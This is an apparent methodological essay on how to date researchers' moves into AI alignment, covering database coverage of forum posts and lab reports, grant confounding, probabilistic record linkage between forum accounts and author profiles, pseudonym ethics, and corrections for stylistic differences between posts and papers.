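Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex by institution and found no papers under Anthropic's name. They also report that OpenAlex holds most arXiv papers, so some of Anthropic's papers were probably in the database without a link to the company. A study that follows individuals could still find those papers through their authors, but it wouldn't show when someone joined Anthropic.

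### How a web page gets into a database

Databases generally collect records from particular indexes and repositories, rather than searching the web for research and judging what they find. According to OpenAlex's *Getting indexed*, a work has to be in one of the indexes or repositories that OpenAlex already collects records from. OpenAlex's list of its main sources includes no forum or laboratory blog. Dimensions has a similar rule and lists five sources: Crossref, PubMed, PubMed Central, arXiv and the Japanese platform J-STAGE. A post can be influential and widely cited without qualifying for either database.

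Semantic Scholar also collects papers from the open web, so it may include a few laboratory reports that the others lack. It is much less likely to include forum posts that have no PDF.

The most dependable way to get a paper into publication databases is to give it a DOI, because registering one also supplies the title, authors and date that the databases collect. Chavarro, Alperin and Willinsky (2025), in *A caminho da indexação universal*, looked at 47,625 active journals that use the same free publishing software. OpenAlex held at least one article from 71% of them, and from 97% of the journals with Crossref DOIs.

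Blog posts can also have DOIs. TagTeam's *Rogue Scholar citation tracking launches to production* (2025) describes Rogue Scholar, an archive that gives science blog posts DOIs and standard metadata so that software can track citations to them. A DOI shows only that someone registered the post, so it isn't evidence of its quality.

Authors can also deposit a copy in a repository. According to OpenAlex's *Repositories*, OpenAlex checks about 5,000 repository connections daily and normally creates a new work for any new record that doesn't match an existing one. After arXiv rejected a PDF of Steven Byrnes's series of forum posts on brain-like AI, Byrnes put it on OSF, a repository for research in any field.

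Repository copies can cause new errors. If a repository gives its copy of a published paper a new DOI and doesn't mention the publisher's DOI, OpenAlex treats the copy as a separate work. When OpenAlex first collects from a repository, it also takes in the entire back catalogue. If a laboratory connected its website as a repository, hundreds of old reports could appear between one snapshot and the next. Many people might then appear to have taken up alignment years earlier than the first snapshot showed.

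The third route is to write a paper version, usually for arXiv, which can take much longer than writing the post. One post about why people work on the theory of AI agents took perhaps 20 hours to write and more than 100 to convert. Much of the extra time went into new material, figures and citations. An author who has already reached the intended readers may see little reason to do this work.

Google Scholar, by contrast, can read citation details from tags in a web page. In *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum*, a January 2023 discussion, one participant describes adding such tags to a personal site. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* reports that posts from a neighbouring effective altruism forum began to appear in November 2022. Some had the wrong titles, and nobody in the discussion knew how Google had selected the posts. Google Scholar offers no bulk download,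 so it is more useful for looking up single works than for reconstructing thousands of careers.

### What happens to particular works

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. It examines why some neural networks suddenly learn a general rule long after they memorise their training examples. arXiv rejected the post twice, first as a PDF printed from the web page and then as a typeset document. A paper based on the research, with a new title and three more authors, reached arXiv in January 2023. A study that dates works by their arXiv year would record this research a year late, although the delay was five months.

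Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) appeared there on 21 May 2024 and described interpretable features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. arXiv now also has a version, which databases can collect. Before that version was posted, trajectories built from arXiv records could not include the paper for any of its 26 authors. A database that dates the paper by its arXiv version will still place it too late in all of their trajectories.

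*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can report on their own internal states. It appeared on the same site in October 2025 and on arXiv in January 2026, a short delay that still moves the work into the next year.

Some research never reaches arXiv. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* presents early results and minor findings, some of which the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". The team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. One of the posts comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. If someone's first alignment research appears in a post like this, a database of papers will date their arrival in the field to their first alignment paper instead.

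These cases show what can go wrong, but they are all fairly prominent, so they can't show how often it happens. To estimate that, a study could take complete publication lists from researchers' own websites, draw a random sample of works, and look up each title in every database. It should record late dates separately from missing works, since a database can hold nearly everything and still misdate many topic switches.

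### Why some researchers lose more than others

Kirchner and colleagues grouped the forum posts and arXiv papers by the similarity of their embeddings. They chose five clusters and named them based on the most frequent authors and words in each. Work on human values, AI governance and the foundations of alignment tended to appear on the forum, while work on language models and on training AI agents tended to appear on arXiv.

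The gap therefore affects which topics researchers appear to move into, as well as when they appear to move. Suppose two roboticists take up alignment in the same month. One trains agents from human feedback and publishes on arXiv, while the other works on the theory of rational agents and posts on the forum. Anyone who looked only at papers would find only the first, and could conclude that roboticists move into applied alignment and hardly ever into theory.

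A few people wrote much of the work in the foundations cluster. Its five most prolific authors have 444 author credits across the cluster's 988 works, so they wrote up to 45% of them (less if they wrote some together). In the language-model cluster, the top five wrote at most 13%. Excluding the forum would remove the long records of a few theorists, including 44 works by someone who used the pseudonym "Diffractor".

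It would also remove many people with short records, since most researchers in the data had fewer than five works. Suppose someone has three works, each with the same independent chance q of being on arXiv. The chance that at least two are there, the minimum for showing a change of topic, is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If each of a researcher's three works independently has probability q of being in the database, the chance that at least two are included is 16% with q = 0.25, arXiv's share on the narrow definition, and 80% with q = 0.71, its share on the wide definition. In practice, people tend to publish in the same places repeatedly, so some will have all three works in the database and others none.

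All of this describes 2022. Laboratories and conferences have changed a great deal since then, and the balance between theory and applied work on each site may have changed too. A new study should measure coverage separately for each topic, because an overall figure of, say, 70% could combine 95% for language models with 20% for theory.

### Four effects on a trajectory

Missing posts can change a trajectory in four ways. The first row of the table is Zhang's actual record, and the others are variations on it.

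| Effect | Full record | Papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Late switch | Robotics papers to 2021, alignment posts in 2022, alignment papers from 2023 | Switch in 2023 |
| Missing switch | Robotics papers to 2021, alignment posts in 2022 and 2023, robotics papers from 2024 | Robotics throughout |
| False exit | Robotics papers to 2021, then alignment posts and laboratory reports | Career ends in 2021 |
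| Person who never appears | Alignment posts only, from 2022 | No record |

The delay between a researcher's first post on a topic and their first paper on it depends on where they work and what they work on. Nanda and Lieberum's research took five months to reach arXiv, while other posts take years or never get there. Moving every topic switch back by the average delay would therefore date some switches too early and others too late.

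Publication databases mostly miss switches by people who try alignment and then leave. If a robotics researcher spends two years on alignment and then returns to robotics, the database may show only a two-year gap, which could equally be parental leave or a slow project. A study using these records would then find that few people leave alignment after a short time, because the database has no record of alignment work by most of those who did.

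False exits, in which people continue their research but disappear from the database, make estimates of how many people stay too low. Suppose 10% of alignment researchers leave research each year, and another 10% remain in the field but start to publish only on laboratory websites. After three years, 0.9³ = 73% are still doing research, but only 0.8³ = 51% still appear in the database. If laboratories put a growing share of their research on their own sites, the field would seem to be losing people faster, even if the real rate of leaving stayed the same.

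Publication databases omit people who have never published a paper, such as someone who goes straight from a philosophy degree to writing forum posts about alignment. These people are missing from both the population of researchers and the count of topic switches. Leaving them out makes the field seem more dependent on established machine-learning researchers than it is, and correcting the dates recorded for known researchers can't fix this.

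Incomplete lists of papers have similar effects. If a study had taken its alignment papers from Kirchner and colleagues' original arXiv list, many researchers would have appeared to lose interest after 2019.

### A grant that came after the change

Suppose Zhang published the two forum posts on misspecified rewards in March and June 2022, received a grant for alignment research in November 2022, and put the first paper on reward hacking on arXiv in May 2023. In a papers-only database, Zhang has four robotics papers before the grant and only alignment papers after it. The funder could easily conclude that Zhang changed topic because of the grant.

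The posts rule that out, at least for Zhang's first work on alignment. They may even have helped Zhang get the grant, if the funder read them. The grant may still have kept Zhang from returning to robotics in 2023. A funder would want to know whether its grant brought a researcher into the field or kept one there.

Comparing grant recipients with unsuccessful applicants doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 200 roboticists apply for grants, 100 receive them, and the grants have no effect. Whether or not they receive money, 80% of the applicants who had already posted about alignment publish their first paper on it in 2023, as do 20% of the rest. Because the funder prefers people who have already posted, a larger share of recipients than of unsuccessful applicants will publish, and the grants will appear to have worked.

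| | Had already posted | Had not posted | First alignment paper in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 funded applicants | 70 | 30 | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| 100 unsuccessful applicants | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

In the papers-only data, the grants seem to raise the chance of moving into alignment by 30 percentage points. With forum posts included, a study can compare grant recipients with non-recipients separately among people who had posted and people who hadn't. The difference is then zero in both groups.

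The award date is sometimes the wrong dividing line. If the funder had announced the programme in January 2022, Zhang might have written the posts to strengthen an application. A careful study would look for alignment work from before the announcement, and treat any work done between the announcement and the award as a possible effect of the programme.

### Should forum posts count?

The main objection to including posts is that their quality varies widely and most have had no formal review. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a 2024 discussion, one participant compares different posts to unreviewed papers, textbook chapters, news reports and primary sources. A study that counted all of these posts as research would measure how much people write on the forum.

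Posts also take little effort to publish. A roboticist may spend an evening writing a post about the dangers of AI and then go back to robotics. If one post counts as a change of topic, the data will contain many changes that never happened. A few people have written more than a hundred posts, so they would dominate any measure based on the number of works.

A post's quality matters less when the aim is to find out what someone was working on. Even a bad post about reward hacking is evidence that its author was thinking about the topic. Databases already include preprints, so excluding posts for lack of peer review would be inconsistent. *AI Safety for Everyone* avoids this inconsistency by excluding both.

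A study can filter out weak posts by requiring a minimum score from reader votes, such as 25 points. This is simple and removes many posts that few people found useful. But scores also depend on how well known the author is and how many people were reading the forum that year. A newcomer's first post will probably score lower than an equally good one by a regular, and that first post is often the one that matters for measuring a change of topic. If Zhang's March post scored 15 and the June post scored 40, the threshold would move the start of Zhang's alignment work to June. If both scored below 25, the switch would go back to 2023.

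Comparing each post's score with those of other posts from the same year would correct for growth in readership, but not for the author's reputation. People can also vote on an old post after its author has become well known, so its current score may reflect that later reputation. It would be better to select posts that present an argument, a proof or an experiment. This wouldn't favour well-known authors, but it takes more work, and a study would have to check a sample by hand.

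Because posting takes little effort, a study could add a second requirement. It would date a switch to the first research post on a topic, but count it only if the same person produces another work on that topic within two years. Suppose 100 roboticists each write a research post about alignment, and 20 of them have changed subject. Counting every first post gives 100 switches, of which 80 are false. If 18 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80 write something more on alignment within two years, the stricter rule gives 26 switches, of which 8 (31%) are false. Zhang easily meets the requirement, with a second post in June. Like other rules that require a second work, this one can't yet be applied to recent arrivals, so a study should report them separately.

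Posts therefore seem worth including when dating a researcher's change of topic, but a post should count less than a paper in measures of output. A study could also record the dates of each person's first research post and first paper, and test whether its conclusions depend on which date it uses.

Including forum posts also creates an imbalance, because few other fields have a forum like this. Suppose 100 people move from robotics to alignment in 2021 and 200 in 2022, while 40 move the other way in 2021 and 80 in 2022. If arrivals are dated immediately by forum posts but departures appear only with a robotics paper a year later, the measured net inflow for 2022 is 200 − 40 = 160, while the true figure is 200 − 80 = 120. Using first papers in both directions would make the two flows more comparable, though both would be late.

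Posts may also look different from papers for reasons unrelated to topic. Many posts have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs. On their map of the embeddings, posts and papers tended to lie in different regions, although the two overlapped. Some of this separation is because theory was more common on the forum, but the more informal style of posts may also contribute. A researcher who moved from papers to posts on the same subject could therefore appear to have changed topic. When the same research exists as both a post and a paper, as Nanda and Lieberum's does, the distance between the two gives a rough idea of how much a change of format adds to the apparent change of topic.

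## Joining forum records to publication records

A researcher's forum posts and papers sit in separate databases with no common identifier. Combining them into one trajectory requires identifying which forum account and author profile belong to the same person, a task known as record linkage, and allowing for the difference in style between posts and papers.

### What a forum record contains

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, so their records have the same fields. The table draws on *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* (2018), *Struct Post*, which documents third-party software for reading forum posts, and LessWrong's guide to its editor.

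| Field | Contents | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Username and a short form of it for web addresses | One person may have several accounts |
| Display name | A real name or a pseudonym | The owner may change it |
| Co-authors | Other accounts that the author has added | Not proof of who wrote what |
| Dates | Separate dates for creation, posting and modification | Only the posting date shows when the post became public |
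| Text | The current version | It may include later edits |
| Score and votes | Totals on the day of collection | The Alignment Forum keeps its own score |
| Tags | Subject labels | Readers may add them years later |
| Link | The address of an outside page, if the post points to one | The page may be much older than the post |

Edits can make a person's topics appear in the wrong order. Suppose someone posts about reward hacking in 2022 and adds a long section on interpretability to the post in 2024. The record keeps its 2022 posting date, so a classifier that reads the current text could place the interpretability work two years early. The modification date at least shows which posts to check, and researchers can look for archived copies of those that affect whether or when a topic switch is recorded.

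LessWrong's guide describes co-authors as "purely for display and karma attribution purposes" (karma is the forum's reputation score). An author needs at least 1 karma or a moderator's review to add co-authors, so newcomers may name their collaborators in the text instead. The tutorial's example query returns only the account that submitted the post. A script that copies this query would credit a jointly written post to that account alone and omit it from the other authors' records, even if it was their first alignment work.

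### Collecting the posts

LessWrong's documentation for AI agents lists addresses from which a program can fetch posts, comments, tags and user pages as plain text, with at most 100 items per list. The forum also accepts queries in GraphQL, a language in which a program specifies which fields to return. According to the GraphQL tutorial, some queries are hard or impossible, such as finding one user's replies to another, so it is usually simpler to download everything and filter afterwards. One participant in *Database dumps of the EA Forum*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, reports having downloaded all the posts and comments from that site and LessWrong. LessWrong had about 46,000 public posts by May 2026, a tiny fraction of the number of works in OpenAlex.

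The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* is a ready-made alternative that saves a good deal of work by putting posts and papers in one format. Volunteers at StampyAI, a group that answers questions about AI safety, maintain it. They ask users to cite Kirchner and colleagues, whose 2022 collection the dataset continues. The version on its page in May 2025 held 14,271 documents from the forums, arXiv, laboratory websites, personal blogs and video transcripts. Every entry has a title, authors, text, web address and publication date, and some also have scores, tags or a DOI.

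StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* doesn't cover whole careers. It is limited to alignment and safety, so it should lack Wei Zhang's robot-learning papers, which are needed to identify the earlier topic. It includes only selected LessWrong posts, so a missing post may still have been published. It may also miss researchers who entered the field recently, because its newest file was nine months old in August 2024. A study of topic changes would do better to collect the forum posts itself and use the dataset to find laboratory reports and blogs.

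### Removing duplicates

According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, every new Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong automatically. A non-member's submission to the Alignment Forum goes up on LessWrong immediately, but the decision to accept it may take three days. Collecting from LessWrong alone should therefore catch each post once, with the date it became public. Anyone who combines lists from both sites can remove duplicates by comparing the post identifiers in the web addresses, which is safer than comparing titles.

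Copies on the Effective Altruism Forum are harder to match because that site has its own database. LessWrong used to let users post to both sites at once but removed the feature because it caused too many bugs. Older cross-posts may have a field that identifies them. For newer ones, a study has to compare authors, titles and text.

A post can relate to a paper in at least three ways. It may announce a paper that is already out, in which case the paper's date is the right one and the post adds nothing. It may come first and grow into a paper, as Nanda and Lieberum's did, in which case the post gives the better date. Or it may only link to something old. If Zhang had used the forum in 2022 to share two robot-learning papers from 2020, counting those posts as new work would have given two works on robots and two on alignment for 2022. That tie could have moved the measured date of the switch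 to 2023.

Matching on URLs in the text, arXiv numbers and DOIs will find most of these pairs, and a person can then read both versions to decide how they are related. It is better to keep both records, count them as one work, and store both dates, because one version may contain results that the other lacks. In the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former member of the Transformer Circuits team points out that the web versions of the team's reports contain many results missing from arXiv.

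### From an account to an author profile

The safest evidence comes from the account's owner. Some people use their full name on the forum, and others give it in their biography with an employer or a personal website. The best evidence is a website that lists both the person's papers and the forum account. An account whose owner has not publicly attached a name to it should be excluded at this point, because the remaining steps only help decide which of several researchers with the same name owns a named account.

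Links from posts to papers often show which researcher an account belongs to. If an account named Wei Zhang presents "our new paper", and a Wei Zhang is among the paper's authors, the account almost certainly belongs to that Wei Zhang. A link posted without any claim of authorship is much weaker evidence, because people mostly share other people's papers.

Shared co-authors are the next best evidence. Suppose Zhang wrote a post with someone whose account is already reliably linked to an author profile, and one of the many Wei Zhangs in the database has published with that person. The two are probably the same Zhang, because it would be quite a coincidence for two Wei Zhangs to have worked with the same colleague. But if the colleague's link is wrong, Zhang's may be wrong too.

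Tuccari and colleagues matched Italian academics to Scopus profiles without a shared identifier, and they describe two complications that also apply here. A person in one source may be absent from the other, so the best candidate is not always a match. A person may also have several entries, as Zhang would if a database split the papers between two profiles. A study that linked the account only to the closest profile would miss the papers in the other, but it could use a personal website listing all the papers to link both profiles to the account.

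### Adding up the evidence

*Probabilistic Linking*, an Australian government guide, credits the usual way of combining such evidence to Fellegi and Sunter (1969). Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for an open-source linkage program, sets out its three quantities. The chance that two records agree on some item if they belong to the same person is m. The chance that they agree if they belong to different people is u. The chance that a randomly chosen pair belongs to the same person, before any comparison, is λ. Agreement on an item has the weight

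log₂(m/u)

and disagreement has the weight log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

Suppose true matches agree on the full name 95% of the time and false ones 0.1% of the time. Agreement on the name then has a weight of log₂(0.95/0.001) = 9.9. If 40% of true matches and 0.1% of false ones share a co-author, a shared co-author has a weight of log₂(0.4/0.001) = 8.6. The two weights add up to 18.5, which multiplies the odds of a match by 380,000.

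How much evidence a match needs depends on how many wrong pairs there are. Suppose there are 1,000 named forum accounts and 10,000 author profiles, and 500 people have one of each. Only 500 of the 10 million possible pairs are true matches, so λ is 1 in 20,000 and the starting weight is −14.3. A matching name and a shared co-author raise the weight to 4.2, which gives odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% probability that the pair is a true match.

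| Evidence | Weight before adding −14.3 | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Full name agrees, co-authors not compared | 9.9 | 4.5% |
| Full name agrees, no shared co-author | 9.2 | 2.8% |
| Full name and a co-author agree | 18.5 | 95% |
| Common full name (u = 0.005) and a co-author agree | 16.2 | 79% |
| Rare full name (u = 0.0001) and a co-author agree | 21.9 | 99.5% |

The 4.5% for a full name is low because, with u at 0.001, an account shares its name with about ten wrong profiles on average. Finding no shared co-author barely changes the result, because most true matches don't have one either.

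The last two rows show why matching should adjust for how common a name is. Without the adjustment, the estimated match probability would be too high for Wei Zhang and too low for someone with a name that nobody else has. Splink can adjust automatically by giving more weight to agreement on an unusual name. Even then, a fixed cutoff of 95% would exclude people with common names, many of them Chinese, because they need more evidence to reach the same probability.

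Adding weights is valid only if the items are roughly independent within true matches and within false ones. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns against using fields that largely predict each other, such as city and postcode. Institutions and co-authors have the same problem, since colleagues often write together. If a shared institution has m = 0.6 and u = 0.01, adding its weight of 5.9 would raise the 95% to 99.9%. But if everyone who shares a co-author also shares an institution, the correct probability is still 95%.

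Random pairs of accounts and profiles are nearly all false matches, so the share of them that agree is a good estimate of u. To estimate m, a study can use people whose websites confirm both records, although these people may use their full names more consistently than others do. Winkler (2000), in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, describes a method that needs no confirmed matches. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating which pairs match and using those estimates to update m and u.

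Most studies that use these weights accept pairs above one cutoff, reject pairs below a lower one, and have a person check those in between. For alignment, it would be sensible to check every link that produces a switch, because a wrong link joins one person's posts about alignment to another person's papers on something else. If a study accepts 200 links with an average probability of 95%, about ten of them are wrong, and most of those will look like switches into alignment.

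### Why topic should get no weight

Using topic agreement to join forum records to publication records would be circular, as it is in author profiles, because it would hide the people who change topic. Topic agreement is still tempting as evidence because it is available for every pair.

Suppose 80% of true matches agree on topic and 5% of false ones do. Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by 16, and disagreement multiplies them by 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. Suppose also that names and co-authors already give odds of 19 to 1 that the links for two researchers are correct. One researcher has always worked on alignment, and including topic raises the probability of the correct link from 95% to 99.7%. The other has papers on robots and posts on alignment, and including topic lowers the probability to 80%. A cutoff of 90% would keep the first link but exclude the second, so the study would miss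 a researcher who changed topic.

Matching on shared references has much the same effect, since people who change subject also change what they cite. Tuccari and colleagues found that citation overlap was the best single source of evidence for matching Italian academics. It is useful for building a register of academics, but a study of switches shouldn't match people this way.

Human reviewers can unintentionally use topic to match records, so they should decide from names, websites, employers and co-authors, and write down which of these they used.

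### Who is lost when pseudonyms stay closed

Linking only declared identities leaves out people who post under pseudonyms, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. *Consider changing your forum username to your real name* notes that a pseudonym can make it easier to speak openly without people outside the community connecting the post to its author. A roboticist who is curious about alignment but unsure what colleagues would think has good reason to use one. The study would still find that person's papers, but it would miss the earlier forum posts and date the switch too late.

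Zhang's posts appeared under the handle "wz_align". If the account's biography gives a full name and a laboratory, the study can link the account to Zhang's papers and date the switch to 2022. If the biography is empty, the study should not make the link, because guessing from a handle is a poor basis for publishing someone's name. It should then give only the interval that the papers support, 2021 to 2023.

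A change in the share of people who post under their real names can also create a false trend. Suppose everyone who moves into alignment posts about it one year before writing a paper, and only posts under real names can be matched to papers. If 40% of them use their real names in 2018, the average switch is recorded 0.6 years late. If 80% do in 2025, it is recorded 0.2 years late. Researchers would seem to be moving into alignment sooner, though only their naming habits had changed.

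Without identifying anyone, a study can count the alignment posts that come from unnamed accounts each year and follow each account's topics within the forum. But it can't show whether an account's owner has also written papers. If there are 1,000 paper authors and 300 unnamed accounts, and nobody has more than one account, the total number of people is between 1,000 and 1,300. That range is narrow enough for many questions.

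A study could also invite forum users to report privately when they began working on alignment and what they did before. The people who answer won't be typical, but they will have agreed to take part.

### Recognising an author by style

Tests suggest that writing style is weak evidence of shared authorship across different kinds of writing, so software may not reliably match a researcher's forum posts to their papers. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan-fiction site and tested whether software could tell if two texts had the same author. The best F1 was 0.89 when both texts were reviews and 0.77 when one was a review and the other a forum post. On English news articles and tweets, the best F1 was 0.87.

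Those scores come from sets in which half the pairs had the same author. A method that correctly classifies 77% of same-author pairs and 77% of different-author pairs has a weight of log₂(0.77/0.23) = 1.7, compared with 9.9 for a full name. If it compared one account with 10,000 profiles, it would wrongly accept about 2,300 of them. Kiefer and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the texts grew further apart in time. For reviews, F1 dropped from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts written nine to ten years apart, which is a problem for studies of whole careers.

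Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested 47 neural models on finding other texts by the same author. The highest rate at which any model put a correct text among its first five results was 84% for research papers and 23% for blogs. These figures are for matching texts of the same kind, and matching a forum post to a paper could be harder. Huang and colleagues suggest that the organisation of topics may help models with papers. If so, the models would do worst on researchers who had changed topic.

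In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that language models can now cheaply identify many people from what they write online, and that pseudonyms protect users much less than they tend to assume. For their tests on Hacker News and Reddit, they avoided truly pseudonymous accounts, and they withheld details of their system to prevent misuse. They also found that few users openly link their accounts to another platform, and noted that those who do may care less about anonymity, which could also bias a sample of declared accounts.

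The sensible rule is not to try to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, even privately, because a file of names and accounts can leak. Revealing who someone is could lose them a job or expose them to harassment, and a mistake would attribute one person's opinions to another. The main argument for identifying people is that their posts are already public and the dates would be more accurate. But someone who posts under a pseudonym has not published the connection to their name, and a study of how a field grows would gain very little, perhaps a year's accuracy for some of the field's members.

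Declared identities also need some care, because someone who used a real name in 2022 may since have removed it. Researchers working from an old download should check display names again before publishing and respect any changes. They can usually publish totals and keep the linked records private. Kiefer and colleagues replaced the usernames in their dataset and restricted it to research, although anyone could read the original site without logging in.

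### When a change of venue looks like a change of topic

Once a researcher's forum account is linked to their publications, the combined record contains both formal abstracts and informal posts. Their embeddings may differ because of format alone, and this difference could be mistaken for a change of topic.

To measure how strong the effect of genre can be, Kiefer and colleagues described each author's stories, reviews and forum posts by thousands of stylistic features and plotted the results. The points grouped mostly by genre, even though the same people had written in several genres. Topic embeddings should depend less on style than those features do, but there is no reason to expect them to be unaffected by it.

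The simplest correction is to subtract the average position of all posts from each post's position, and the average position of all papers from each paper's. This removes any constant difference between the sources, but it also removes real differences in subject. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, for example, theory was more common on the forum than on arXiv.

A second approach pairs posts and papers that have the same content, such as a paper and the post it was based on. The average difference within these pairs is the effect of format alone, and the study subtracts it from every post.

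An invented example shows how much the two corrections can differ. Each text has two numbers, one for topic (0 is robotics and 1 is alignment theory) and one for style (0 is a paper and 1 is a post). The average paper is at (0.2, 0) and the average post is at (0.8, 1), so the difference between the averages is (0.6, 1). When a paper and a post have the same content, only the style number changes, so the paired difference is (0, 1).

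| Researcher | Paper | Later post | Raw distance | After subtracting source averages | After subtracting the paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on theory | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Moves from robotics to theory | (0.2, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The raw distances hardly distinguish the two careers. Subtracting the source averages hides the real switch and makes the researcher who stayed on theory appear to have switched. The paired correction gets both careers right. The example is deliberately extreme, and the two corrections would agree if posts and papers covered the same mixture of topics. A study could get closer to that by calculating the averages from posts and papers on one narrow subject.

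Most posts never become papers, and the pairs include only those that do. These posts are probably more like papers to begin with, so the correction may be too small for a loose, speculative post. The correction may also fail on other genres. For each pair of genres, Kiefer and colleagues listed the 100 features of style that stayed most stable between the two, and the lists for different pairs often shared few features. A correction learned from forum posts may therefore not work for laboratory reports, which should have their own pairs.

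The third approach uses written criteria for each topic instead of embeddings. A person or a language model applies the same criteria to every text. For example, a text could count as alignment work if the usual definition of alignment describes its main question. The labeller should ignore format and vocabulary, and the instructions should settle doubtful cases in advance, such as a robotics paper that mentions safety in its last paragraph. Labels don't measure how far apart two texts are, and changing the criteria means labelling everything again, but a reader can check any label against the text.

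### Testing the corrections

No published study seems to have tested these three approaches on alignment posts. Treny Ortega found that subtracting an average position made embedding models agree more. This is encouraging, but the finding concerned publications from different disciplines, and agreement between models doesn't show that a correction is right.

A study can easily test the paired correction by setting some pairs aside. With 60 pairs, it could estimate the difference from 40 and apply it to the other 20. Each corrected post should then be closer to its own paper than to other papers on the same subject. A similar check works for labels, since a post and a paper with the same content should get the same label. If the labels matched in 45 of 50 pairs, agreement would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. But a labeller that called everything "alignment" would get 100% agreement,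 so experts should also label a sample of posts and a sample of papers separately to measure accuracy.

Source averages need a different test, because their main risk is erasing real changes. A study could use CVs to group researchers by whether they changed topic, venue, both or neither. A good correction gives large distances for the two groups that changed topic and small distances for the two that didn't. People who kept their topic but moved from papers to posts would reveal false switches, and people who changed both would show whether the correction preserves real ones. All three approaches should get this test, since a correction that works on matched pairs could still fail on ordinary posts.

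Until someone has run such tests, written criteria seem the best choice for dating a switch, because dating only requires deciding whether each work belongs to a topic. For measuring distances, the paired correction is preferable to source averages. A study can also calculate distances separately among papers and among posts. If Zhang's later papers are far from the earlier ones, the forum's style can't have caused the difference, although the posts are still needed to date the switch.
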